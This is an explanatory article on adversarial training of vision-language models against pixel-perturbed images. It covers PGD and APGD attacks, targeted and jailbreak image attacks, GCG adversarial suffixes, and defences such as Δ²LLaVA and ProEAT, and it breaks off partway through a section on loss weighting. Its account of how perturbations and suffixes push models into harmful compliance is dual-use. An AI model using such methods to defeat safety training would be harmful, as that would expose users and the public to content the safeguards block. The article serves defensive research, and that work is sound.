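# Adversarial training of whole vision-language models against perturbed images

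## How perturbed images mislead vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and some text and writes text in reply. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Like the image classifiers that preceded them, VLMs can be misled by changes to an image's pixels that a person barely notices. An attacker can use such changes to make a VLM describe things that are not there, write a sentence the attacker chose, or comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Adversarial training is a defence against images changed in this way. The developer generates them during training by attacking the model, and trains the model to respond properly to them. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers in the 2010s, later applied it to the part of a VLM that processes the image, and since 2025 have applied it to whole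 VLMs.

### From pixels to words

Much of this research uses LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but its weights are public and its design is about as simple as a VLM's can be. A small network called the projector connects the image encoder, CLIP, to the language model, Vicuna.

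Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a yellow train and asks LLaVA to describe it. The software crops and resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP divides it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives the 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and a fitting caption similar feature vectors (long lists of numbers that represent content). CLIP's 24 layers produce one such vector for each patch, and the two-layer projector maps each vector into the space that Vicuna uses for words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls the results visual tokens. LLaVA joins the 576 visual tokens to the tokens of the user's request and passes them to Vicuna, which has 32 layers in the seven-billion-parameter version that *From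 One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) uses. Vicuna computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats until the caption is complete.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, trained the first LLaVA in two stages and left the image encoder unchanged in both. During the opening stage only the projector learned, from images with captions. The next stage, visual instruction tuning, updated the projector and the language model together on conversations about images. Both stages minimise the same loss, which Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write as

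$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

Here *x* is the image, *p* is the prompt, *y* is the correct answer, which has *T* tokens, and θ is the model's weights. The loss is small when the model gives each token of the correct answer a high probability. For a ten-token answer, the loss is about 1 if every token has a probability of 0.9 and about 23 if every token has a probability of 0.1.

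Training uses calculus to compute how a small change in each weight would affect this loss. The same software can compute the effect of a small change in each pixel. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore work out, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would make the answer worse.

### Why tiny changes add up

Attackers in this literature work within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single pixel value may change. A colour image stores three values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by at most four levels, so a value of 128 can end anywhere from 124 to 132. In symbols, the perturbation δ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust CLIP* that changes of 2/255 are completely imperceptible, while a user who pays close attention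 could notice changes of 4/255.

The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why this matters with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts each of *n* values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size *m*, the total grows by ε*mn*. An image for LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 values. With a budget of 8/255 and weights of average size 0.001, the total would grow by about 10.6. If that total were the log-odds of one word against another, the odds would increase by a factor of about 40,000.

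Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight in the example has size 0.001, random shifts of plus or minus 8/255 typically move the score by about 0.018, nearly 600 times less than the attack does. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits misread 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on digits with random noise lowered the error only to 86.2%, whereas training on attacked digits lowered it to 17.9%. A developer who wants a robust model therefore has to find harmful perturbations to train on.

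A VLM is far from a linear sum, and the linear explanation of why deep networks fail is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption and found that networks behave less linearly along the attacker's direction than along random ones. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews rival explanations, including that classifiers learn to use faint patterns that carry information about the category but are easy for an attacker to overwrite. The arithmetic above is best taken as showing that a large number of inputs is enough to create the problem in a simple linear model. Adversarial training does not require knowing the cause, because it only needs a procedure for finding images that mislead the model.

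### What an attacker optimises

In an untargeted attack the attacker wants the model to be wrong and does not mind how. The search looks for the perturbation that raises the loss on the correct answer as far as the budget allows:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y)$$

A targeted attack replaces the correct answer with a text of the attacker's choosing, $y^{\text{tgt}}$, and lowers the loss on that:

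$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y^{\text{tgt}})$$

An untargeted attack might make the model caption the yellow train as a bus or a crowd of people. A targeted one might make the caption read "Sell your stocks", one of six target texts that Schlarmann and colleagues tried on the undefended LLaVA-1.5. Jailbreak images are a related attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes their objective as raising the probability that the output contains forbidden content. Attackers often allow much larger perturbations for these images.

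Computing these gradients requires the model's weights, known as white-box access. Black-box attackers lack the weights, so they must either query the model many times or build the image against a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Of the 65 papers Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 are black-box and 16 assume white-box access. Defence papers nonetheless test mostly against white-box attackers, because they are harder to defend against and a model that withstands them gives some reassurance about weaker attackers.

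### Measuring the damage

Captions are usually scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote for the same image. *CIDEr* (2014) defines the score by comparing short runs of words. A run counts for more if it recurs in the human captions of this image and for less if it appears in captions of many different images, so "yellow train" counts for more than "in the". The score averages the similarity between the model's caption and each human one. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopted a variant that penalises unusual lengths and repeated words, to stop developers from gaming the measure. CIDEr is not a percentage, and scores can exceed 100. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 115.5 for the undefended LLaVA-1.5 on clean images and 3.1 under attack at 4/255. Malik and colleagues got 121.3 on clean images with their own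 build of the same design and a sample of 500 images, so comparisons are safest within one paper.

Images perturbed to attack one model can also mislead another. Schlarmann and colleagues made images to attack OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's score fell to 25.5. Much of the weakness that the attack exploits is evidently in the shared encoder.

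Question answering has its own measure. *VQA* (2015) collected ten human answers to each question and defined accuracy as

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{number of people who gave that answer}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

so that an answer earns full marks if at least three people gave it. The rule is lenient. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) reports that a system which answers "yes" to every yes/no question scores 71% on those questions, because people disagree and more than one answer can collect points. A model under attack can keep a respectable score partly by guessing. The reverse also happens: an attack that uses the reference answers can push a model well below what guessing would earn, all the way to zero.

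Targeted attacks need a different measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. Schlarmann and colleagues count a success only if the target text appears exactly in the output. All their attacks on the undefended LLaVA succeeded, on 25 out of 25 images for each of the six texts, even with perturbations limited to 2/255, which are invisible. However, the rate depends heavily on the number of search steps. They ran 10,000 per image, and the attack did much worse with 500. A model with a low ASR can still be useless, because a caption can avoid the attacker's text and still be wrong. One defended model in their examples never produced the target sentence but described a horse in the snow as a black dog. For this reason, Malik and colleagues report CIDEr alongside ASR.

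### How the search works: PGD and APGD

The standard way to find the perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an untargeted attack it runs as follows.

1. The search begins at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. The model processes the current image, and the software computes the loss and its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
3. The search keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves each value by a small fixed step in that direction.
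4. Any value that has strayed further than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid range of an image goes back inside it.
5. The search repeats the last three operations for a set number of rounds. PGD-3 has three rounds.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\right)$$

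where α is the step size and Π the clipping. A targeted attack steps the other way, with the target text in the loss. When Schlarmann and colleagues generated training images with a budget of 4/255, they used ten rounds and a step of 1/255. A value that starts from the original image and whose gradient never changes sign reaches its limit after four rounds. The remaining rounds serve the values whose best direction changes as the rest of the image changes around them. Each round costs a full pass forward and backward through the network, which is where the expense of adversarial training comes from.

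Mądry and colleagues tested small image classifiers by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. However, Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that PGD's result depends strongly on the step size. With most step sizes, the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so a large number of iterations is poor evidence of a strong attack.

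Their Auto-PGD, or APGD, sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range at once, and carries over part of each previous movement as momentum. At scheduled checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent rounds raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, and it then resumes from the best image found. The user chooses only the number of rounds. APGD beat the best of six PGD settings on 32 of 43 robust classifiers, but the average gap was small. Classifiers kept 54.0% accuracy under APGD and 54.8% under the best PGD setting. Combining attacks had a larger effect. With a group of four, two of them versions of APGD, Croce and Hein cut the robust accuracy of 13 published models by more than ten percentage points from the figures their developers had obtained with weaker attacks.

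Schlarmann and colleagues applied the same lesson to VLMs when they designed APGD-Ensemble. The plain APGD test that Malik and colleagues run attacks one reference caption or answer for 100 rounds in half precision (16-bit arithmetic, which is fast but coarse). The model's output may then move away from that caption but still resemble another human caption. APGD-Ensemble attacks each of the five human captions of a COCO image in turn. It stops attacking an image once its CIDEr score falls below 10, then attacks the remaining images again in single precision (32-bit), starting from the perturbation that lowered each image's score the most. For questions, it attacks the five most frequent human answers and adds targeted attacks that push the model to answer "Maybe" or "Word". The targeted attacks are presumably included because changing a "yes" to a "no" can still earn points when the human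 answers were divided.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. One robust version of OpenFlamingo had a CIDEr score of 55.6 on COCO under an older single-precision attack at 4/255, but 21.7 under the ensemble. On average, the ensemble took 40 minutes, while the older attack took more than five hours. Plain APGD is therefore likely to overstate a model's robustness.

### Putting the attack inside training

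Adversarial training solves two nested problems, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it. For a VLM the objective reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,p,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta, p, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the untargeted attack described above, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation holds that perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image, as in ordinary training. Training repeats the attack on the updated weights for each new batch, because perturbations that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one.

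If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget can do much harm, but training does not guarantee this. A few rounds of PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so the true maximum may be higher than the loss the developer sees. The objective also does not cover changes outside the budget. Even on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

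Earlier work applied this method to VLMs by training the image encoder alone and then substituting it for the original CLIP. TeCoA, from Mao and colleagues, uses CLIP as a classifier. PGD perturbs a labelled photograph so that its features match the wrong category name, and the encoder learns to match them to the right one. FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, needs no labels. It searches for the perturbed image *z* whose features are furthest from those the original CLIP gives the clean image *x*, and trains the new encoder φ to reduce that distance, with the loss $\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$. Because the new features stay close to the old ones, the projector and the language model work without retraining. The procedure takes two passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with ten rounds of PGD, and needs about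 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

In end-to-end training, the attack gradient runs from the words of the answer back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, so the perturbation depends on the question and the expected answer as well as on the image. A FARE perturbation depends on the image alone and may be wasted on features that the language model would have ignored. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the end-to-end approach in visual instruction tuning. They perturbed images to push the model towards a wrong next token and trained it to predict the correct one anyway. They describe this as the first attempt of its kind.

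The methods also train different weights. TeCoA and FARE train only the encoder. The default version of Malik and colleagues' method keeps the encoder fixed and trains the projector and the language model, the latter through LoRA (small added matrices that leave the original weights alone). The name "end-to-end" thus describes the path of the attack better than the set of weights trained. An encoder that must fit an unchanged VLM has to imitate CLIP's features, and Malik and colleagues argue that this limits how robust it can become. A projector and a language model that are being trained can adapt to quite different features.

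## Training the model to answer correctly on perturbed images

Adversarial visual instruction tuning adds one step to ordinary visual instruction tuning. Before each update, the developer attacks the current model to find an image perturbation that makes the reference answer less likely. The update then trains the model to give the same answer for the perturbed image.

### One training step

Take an invented training example: a photograph of a brown dog on a sofa, the instruction "What is lying on the sofa?" and the answer "A brown dog". For simplicity, count each word of the answer as one token. The loss on token *t* is

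$$\ell_t(\theta;\delta) = -\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ x+\delta,\ p)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer that comes before the token and the other symbols mean the same as before. The loss on the whole answer is the sum of the three token losses. The words of the instruction do not count towards it.

The attack runs three rounds of PGD with a budget of 4/255. The probabilities of the three tokens might change like this:

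| | "A" | "brown" | "dog" | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Perturbed photograph | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4.42 |
| Perturbed photograph after the weight update | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 3.34 |

Because the attack is untargeted, the probability that "dog" loses may go to "cat" for one photograph and to "blanket" for another. The update then moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on the perturbed photograph δ*, with learning rate η:

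$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta;\delta^*)$$

A real update would usually change the probabilities less than the invented one in the table. Over many thousands of examples, such updates move the model towards the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, where the loss is the sum of the token losses.

Most of the correction goes to the words whose probabilities the attack lowered most. The gradient of a token's loss with respect to the correct token's logit (its score before the softmax) is the correct token's probability minus one. For "dog", this gradient is −0.05 on the original photograph and −0.95 on the perturbed one, so the push towards the correct word is 19 times as strong. For "A", which the attack barely affected, the push only doubles.

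A different instruction would lead to a different perturbation. If the same photograph came with the question "What colour is the sofa?", the gradient would point towards pixel changes that alter the sofa's apparent colour, and the model might still recognise the dog.

During training, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words. For example, it scores "dog" after "A brown", even though under attack it might have written "A grey". In use, the model continues from its own output, so one wrong word can lead to others, an effect the training loss does not capture.

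The update treats δ* as a constant, although different weights would have produced a different perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justified this shortcut with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if δ* is the worst perturbation, a small step that lowers the loss on it also lowers the worst-case loss. Three rounds of PGD only approximate the worst perturbation, so the guarantee is also approximate in practice.

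The update does not use the original photograph, but training still limits the loss on it. A perturbation of zero is within the budget, so the loss on the original can never exceed the worst-case loss. The model may still do worse on clean images than a model trained only on them.

### Two recipes

The two main recipes both use LLaVA-1.5 and both train the language model with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix *W* and adds the product of two thin ones:

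$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here α is a fixed scaling number, and *r*, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices. Only *A* and *B* change in training. A typical square matrix in the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 128, *A* and *B* together have about one million, a sixteenth as many. *B* starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. LoRA saves memory on the weight update, but gradients for the attack must still pass through the full language model to reach the pixels.

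Wang and colleagues call their model Δ²LLaVA, for its two layers of defence. The first layer is an image encoder, ΔCLIP, which they trained from scratch on perturbed images. They used DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion images with captions from the web, and mixed the original captions in equal parts with synthetic ones. In each batch, the encoder has to match every image $x_i$ to its own caption $c_i$. One half of the loss is

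$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(c_i))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp\left(\cos(f(x_i+\delta_i),\, g(c_k))/\tau\right)}$$

where *f* is the image encoder, *g* the text encoder, cos the cosine similarity of two feature vectors and τ a learned scaling number. The other half matches each caption to the images in the same way. PGD perturbs the images so that they fit the wrong captions, and the image encoder learns to restore the right pairs. The text encoder learned beforehand on clean data and stays frozen. A captioning loss runs alongside, because early experiments suggested that it improved both clean and robust performance.

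This pre-training began with small images and attacks that took little compute. It used 5.12 billion samples at 112 by 112 pixels with two PGD steps, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 by 336, the resolution LLaVA uses, with four steps. The perturbation budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

The second layer is adversarial visual instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues follow the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with PGD-3 at 4/255 and call the result Δ²LLaVA⁴. They also trained a version at 8/255. LLaVA-1.5 normally freezes the image encoder at this stage, but they train it at a twentieth of the base learning rate.

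Malik and colleagues used AdvXLCLIP-L, a public encoder already trained on perturbed images and captions at web scale. It has the same capacity as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, so size cannot explain its advantage over ordinary CLIP. They used clean images to connect it to Vicuna, as in LLaVA's usual first stage, and attacked the images only during instruction tuning. They call the model with ordinary instruction tuning Align and the one with adversarial instruction tuning Align+AT.

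| | Δ²LLaVA⁴ | Align+AT |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Wang and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
| Image encoder at the start | ΔCLIP-H/14, trained for the project | AdvXLCLIP-L, already public |
| Attack during instruction tuning | PGD-3 at 4/255 | PGD-3 at 4/255 |
| Language model | LoRA | LoRA |
| Image encoder during tuning | Learns slowly | Frozen |
| Same encoder with ordinary tuning | ΔLLaVA | Align |

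The recipes are not fully independent. Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie, who worked on Δ²LLaVA, also helped develop the AdvXL family, which includes AdvXLCLIP-L. Both teams needed an encoder like AdvXLCLIP-L because the same tuning failed when they started from an ordinary CLIP.

### The gain at 4/255

The last row of the table lists the models to compare when judging the effect of adversarial tuning. Comparing Δ²LLaVA⁴ with an undefended LLaVA would also count the effect of the encoder, which accounts for most of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues attacked at 4/255, LLaVA scored 4.4 CIDEr on COCO with the ordinary CLIP encoder, 52.8 with FARE, and 100.1 with ΔCLIP and ordinary tuning. Adversarial tuning raised the ΔCLIP score to 104.4.

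The table below gives the scores under attack at 4/255, with ordinary tuning before the arrow and adversarial tuning after it. Flickr30k is a captioning dataset, like COCO. VQAv2 contains general questions about images, and TextVQA has questions about the writing in them.

| | Wang and colleagues, strong test | Malik and colleagues, plain APGD | Malik and colleagues, APGD-Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
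| COCO (CIDEr) | 100.1 → 104.4 | 102.26 → 102.47 | gain of 4.0 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 62.2 → 63.3 | 60.73 → 59.85 | – |
| VQAv2 (accuracy, %) | 59.6 → 64.9 | 57.82 → 57.48 | gain of 3.2 |
| TextVQA (accuracy, %) | 29.8 → 31.1 | 29.50 → 29.62 | – |

Wang and colleagues' gains look small next to the encoder's because little was left to gain. On COCO, the attack lowered the ordinarily tuned model's score by 20.0 points from its clean score, and the adversarially tuned model's by 12.2. On VQAv2, the drops were 15.2 and 8.9 points. By this measure, adversarial tuning removed about 40% of the remaining damage. The figure is approximate because the clean scores come from all the available images and the attacked scores from 500. Part of the reduction also comes from the adversarially tuned model's slightly lower clean scores.

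Their comparison also does not isolate the effect of the attack. They trained the encoder during the adversarial run, whereas the standard recipe keeps it frozen, so some of the gain could come from training the encoder. Malik and colleagues' experiment is cleaner because they kept the encoder frozen in both models.

Both teams tested on 500 images per dataset, a small sample for differences of this size. At an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error for 500 questions is roughly 2.2 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of that noise, but the published tables give single scores without error bars. The 3.2-point gain on VQAv2 would be weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing because Wang and colleagues found gains on all four datasets with a different encoder.

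Adversarial tuning showed no benefit against targeted attacks at 4/255. Wang and colleagues attacked ten COCO images for each of six target texts, with 5,000 rounds of APGD. The undefended LLaVA produced the target text every time. The models with robust encoders, including TeCoA and FARE, never did, so adversarial tuning could not lower the attacks' success rate any further. Under these attacks, LLaVA's captions averaged 65.2 CIDEr with TeCoA, 80.4 with FARE and 121.1 with ΔCLIP and ordinary tuning. The adversarially tuned Δ²LLaVA⁴ averaged 113.3, somewhat below its ordinarily tuned counterpart, although ten images are too few to conclude much from the difference.

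### What the weaker test missed

Malik and colleagues found that adversarial tuning made almost no difference against plain APGD. The average score under attack at 4/255 fell from 81.50 to 81.16 on COCO and Flickr30k, and the average over four question-answering datasets went from 43.01 to 43.03. Under APGD-Ensemble with the same budget, the tuned model scored 4.0 points higher than the untuned one on COCO and 3.2 higher on VQAv2. These gains are close to the 4.3 and 5.3 points that Wang and colleagues reported using the same attack pipeline, which comes from Schlarmann and colleagues.

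The discrepancy arises because an attack can only give an upper limit on robustness. If it lowers a caption's score to 60, the true worst case is 60 or less. How much less depends on what the attack missed, which can differ between models. For example, on an image with two reference captions, two models might both score 100 after an attack on the first caption, but 40 and 80 after an attack on the second. They would look equally robust if only the first attack were run, but one would score twice as high as the other if both were run and each model's worst result were kept.

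On COCO, Align+AT scored 0.2 points higher than Align under plain APGD and 4.0 points higher under the ensemble. Moving from plain APGD to the stronger ensemble therefore lowered Align's score by about 3.8 points more than Align+AT's. On VQAv2, the difference was about 3.5 points. Within the same budget, Align, the ordinarily tuned model, had more weaknesses that plain APGD failed to find. The comparison does not show which of the ensemble's additions exposed them.

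Researchers usually worry that a weak test will overstate a defence's robustness. A defended model may have learned to give uninformative gradients, which stall a simple attack without removing the weakness. Such a model would do well under plain APGD but lose its advantage under a stronger attack. With Align+AT, the weak test instead overstated the baseline's robustness and hid the benefit of the defence, which is some evidence that Align+AT's robustness is real.

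So a null result under plain APGD is weak evidence that adversarial tuning has no effect. However, an attack stronger than the ensemble could lower both scores again and could widen or close the gap between them.

### Newer models

Both recipes were developed on LLaVA-1.5, and there is little evidence from other designs. Malik and colleagues also tried their robust encoder in OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model and feeds image features into it differently, and the encoder outperformed both CLIP and FARE. They did not adversarially tune OpenFlamingo, so this result supports only the encoder.

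Some researchers still prefer to train only the encoder. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that adversarial training of large VLMs from scratch is impractical because it needs too much computation and data. Their method, DAFT, trains CLIP's image encoder on perturbed images with two losses. One loss, as in FARE, keeps the features close to the original CLIP's features for the clean image. The other pulls them towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. Captions hold more detail than the category names TeCoA uses, so the encoder gets some guidance from language without a language model in the training loop. In one example at 2/255, LLaVA was asked which ride stood in the middle of the picture. It answered "Bus" with the FARE encoder and, correctly, "Ferris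 wheel" with DAFT's.

The objection about training compute applies less to Align+AT than to ΔCLIP, which trains on billions of perturbed samples. Align+AT reuses a public encoder and perturbs images only during instruction tuning.

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained much newer VLMs: Qwen2.5-VL with three and seven billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL with four and eight billion. The models answered questions about medical images such as X-rays, MRI scans and photographs of skin. The dataset had 88,995 image-question pairs, a fifth of which were kept for testing. Each reference answer contains reasoning followed by a conclusion. In the first stage of training, PGD perturbs the image to lower the probability of that whole text, and the model learns to restore it, as in the dog example but with a much longer answer.

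The next stage uses reinforcement learning and has no reference answer. The model writes a group of answers to the same perturbed image, and a separate reward model scores the reasoning in each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \epsilon_{\text{std}}}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average, $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ its sample variance (with a divisor of one less than the number of answers) and $\epsilon_{\text{std}}$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their values are about 1.2, 0, 0 and −1.2. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The attack, for its part, looks for pixel changes that lower the expected reward. This is a real departure from the LLaVA recipes, because the reward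 model judges the quality of the reasoning whether or not the conclusion is correct. Only the opening stage teaches the model the right answer directly.

Pramana and colleagues report that models with standard fine-tuning answered about 95% of questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under a PGD attack. SafeMed-R1 answered 84.45% correctly under the same attack. They also found that models trained to write out their reasoning withstood attacks better than models trained on instructions alone.

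An improvement of 59 percentage points is far larger than anything adversarial tuning achieved on LLaVA, but the baselines are not comparable. Wang and colleagues and Malik and colleagues measured what tuning adds to a model whose encoder is already robust, whereas Pramana and colleagues started from standard Qwen models. Their success is surprising because both LLaVA teams failed when they started from an ordinary CLIP encoder, though the narrower medical task may have made the problem easier. The complete system also uses randomised smoothing, which bases the answer on many noisy copies of the image, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. The 84% figure comes from PGD, a weaker test than APGD-Ensemble, so the model's true robustness could be well below that.

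## Training the model to refuse harmful requests on perturbed images

Adversarial visual instruction tuning teaches the model to give the correct answer despite a perturbed image. That suits a question about a dog on a sofa, but if a user asks for help making a weapon, the developer wants the model to refuse, so the training label is a refusal. This changes what the attack searches for during training. It also creates a new risk that the model will refuse harmless requests.

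### A different text for the attack and the update

In correct-answer training, the attack raises the loss on the reference answer, and the update lowers the loss on that same answer. Refusal training uses two texts. The attack is a targeted one, with a harmful reply as its target text. The update then keeps the resulting perturbation fixed and makes a refusal likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(\theta; x+\delta^*, p, y^{\text{refuse}})$$

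Suppose that the harmful reply begins with "Sure" and the refusal with "Sorry". In an invented example, the probabilities of these first words and the losses on them might change as follows:

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | Loss on "Sure" | Loss on "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 0.11 |
| Perturbed photograph | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 2.30 |
| Perturbed photograph after the weight update | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.39 |

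The first words of a reply strongly influence the rest because the model continues from its own output. A reply that opens with "Sure, here is" will often go on to comply, so an attack may need to target only the opening.

The attack could instead lower the probability of the refusal directly, but it might then find an image that makes the model write nonsense, which is of no use to an attacker. Targeting a harmful reply avoids this, but the perturbation then no longer maximizes the loss that the update reduces, so Danskin's theorem does not justify the update even approximately. The attack also targets only the harmful wording it was given, so if that text begins with "Sure", it could miss a perturbation that makes "Of course" likely.

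Refusal training risks over-refusal because the same refusal is a correct reply to every harmful request. The model can therefore lower its loss by refusing everything, unless the developer also trains it on ordinary questions with ordinary answers. A single reply does not work in correct-answer training, since each question has its own answer.

### ProEAT: features first, then refusals

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025) combined refusal training with a method for stabilising image features in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. The March 2025 version, called ProEAT, begins with the projector. They later renamed the method E2AT.

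This opening stage uses no text. PGD looks for a perturbed image whose features, after the projector, are as far as possible from those of the clean image. The projector then learns to reduce the distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{projector}} = \|F_p(x+\delta^*) - F_p(x)\|_2^2$$

Here $F_p(x)$ is the projector's output for image *x*. The loss resembles FARE's, but FARE's target is the original CLIP's features, which stay fixed, while in ProEAT's formula the projector under training produces both sets of features. A projector that gave the same output for every image would therefore achieve a perfect loss but be useless. This did not happen in practice, as Lu and colleagues report that LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 55% to 53% after adversarial training of the projector.

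The joint stage attacks both the image and the text. Each round of training has three steps:

1. PGD perturbs an image, with a budget of 8/255, to make a harmful reply to the accompanying question likely.
2. A search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) looks for a string of tokens that has the same effect when added to the end of the question. Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot nudge them as it would nudge pixels. It uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries some of them and keeps the best. ProEAT runs 20 rounds of this search.
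3. The model receives the perturbed image and the altered question together and learns to refuse. It also learns to answer ordinary questions about clean images. This step updates the projector and the language model.

The text search takes a lot of compute because it has to test many candidate tokens, and the image search does because it has to run the image encoder in every round. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) saves compute by perturbing token embeddings instead of pixels.

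With *s*\* for the adversarial suffix, ProEAT's two training losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log P_\theta(y^{\text{refuse}} \mid x+\delta^*,\ p+s^*), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, p)$$

Lu and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and paired them with perturbed photographs from ImageNet. To train LLaVA and another VLM, mPLUG-Owl2, they also used ordinary data from LLaVA-Instruct-80K, a set of conversations about images. For a smaller model, Bunny, they used Bunny's own instruction data instead of LLaVA-Instruct-80K.

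When AdvBench questions are paired with unrelated ImageNet photographs, the harm is entirely in the text, so the model can learn to refuse by reading the question and ignoring the image. This suits jailbreak images that carry no meaning of their own, but it doesn't train the model on requests that become harmful only in combination with a picture.

Because the joint stage pairs every perturbed image with a harmful question and every clean image with an ordinary one, the model could also learn to refuse whenever an image is perturbed. The joint stage does not train the model to answer harmless questions about perturbed images, such as a request to caption an attacked photograph of a train. The projector stage may help with these, since it keeps the features of a perturbed image close to those of the clean one.

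### Weighting refusals against ordinary answers

ProEAT adjusts the balance between refusals and ordinary answers during training. For each of the two losses it keeps a moving average:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\mathcal{L}_t$$

Each loss then receives a weight equal to its share of the total:

$$W_{\text{clean}} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}}}{M_{\text{clean}} + M_{\text{adv}}}, \qquad W_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{clean}} + M_{\text{adv}}}$$

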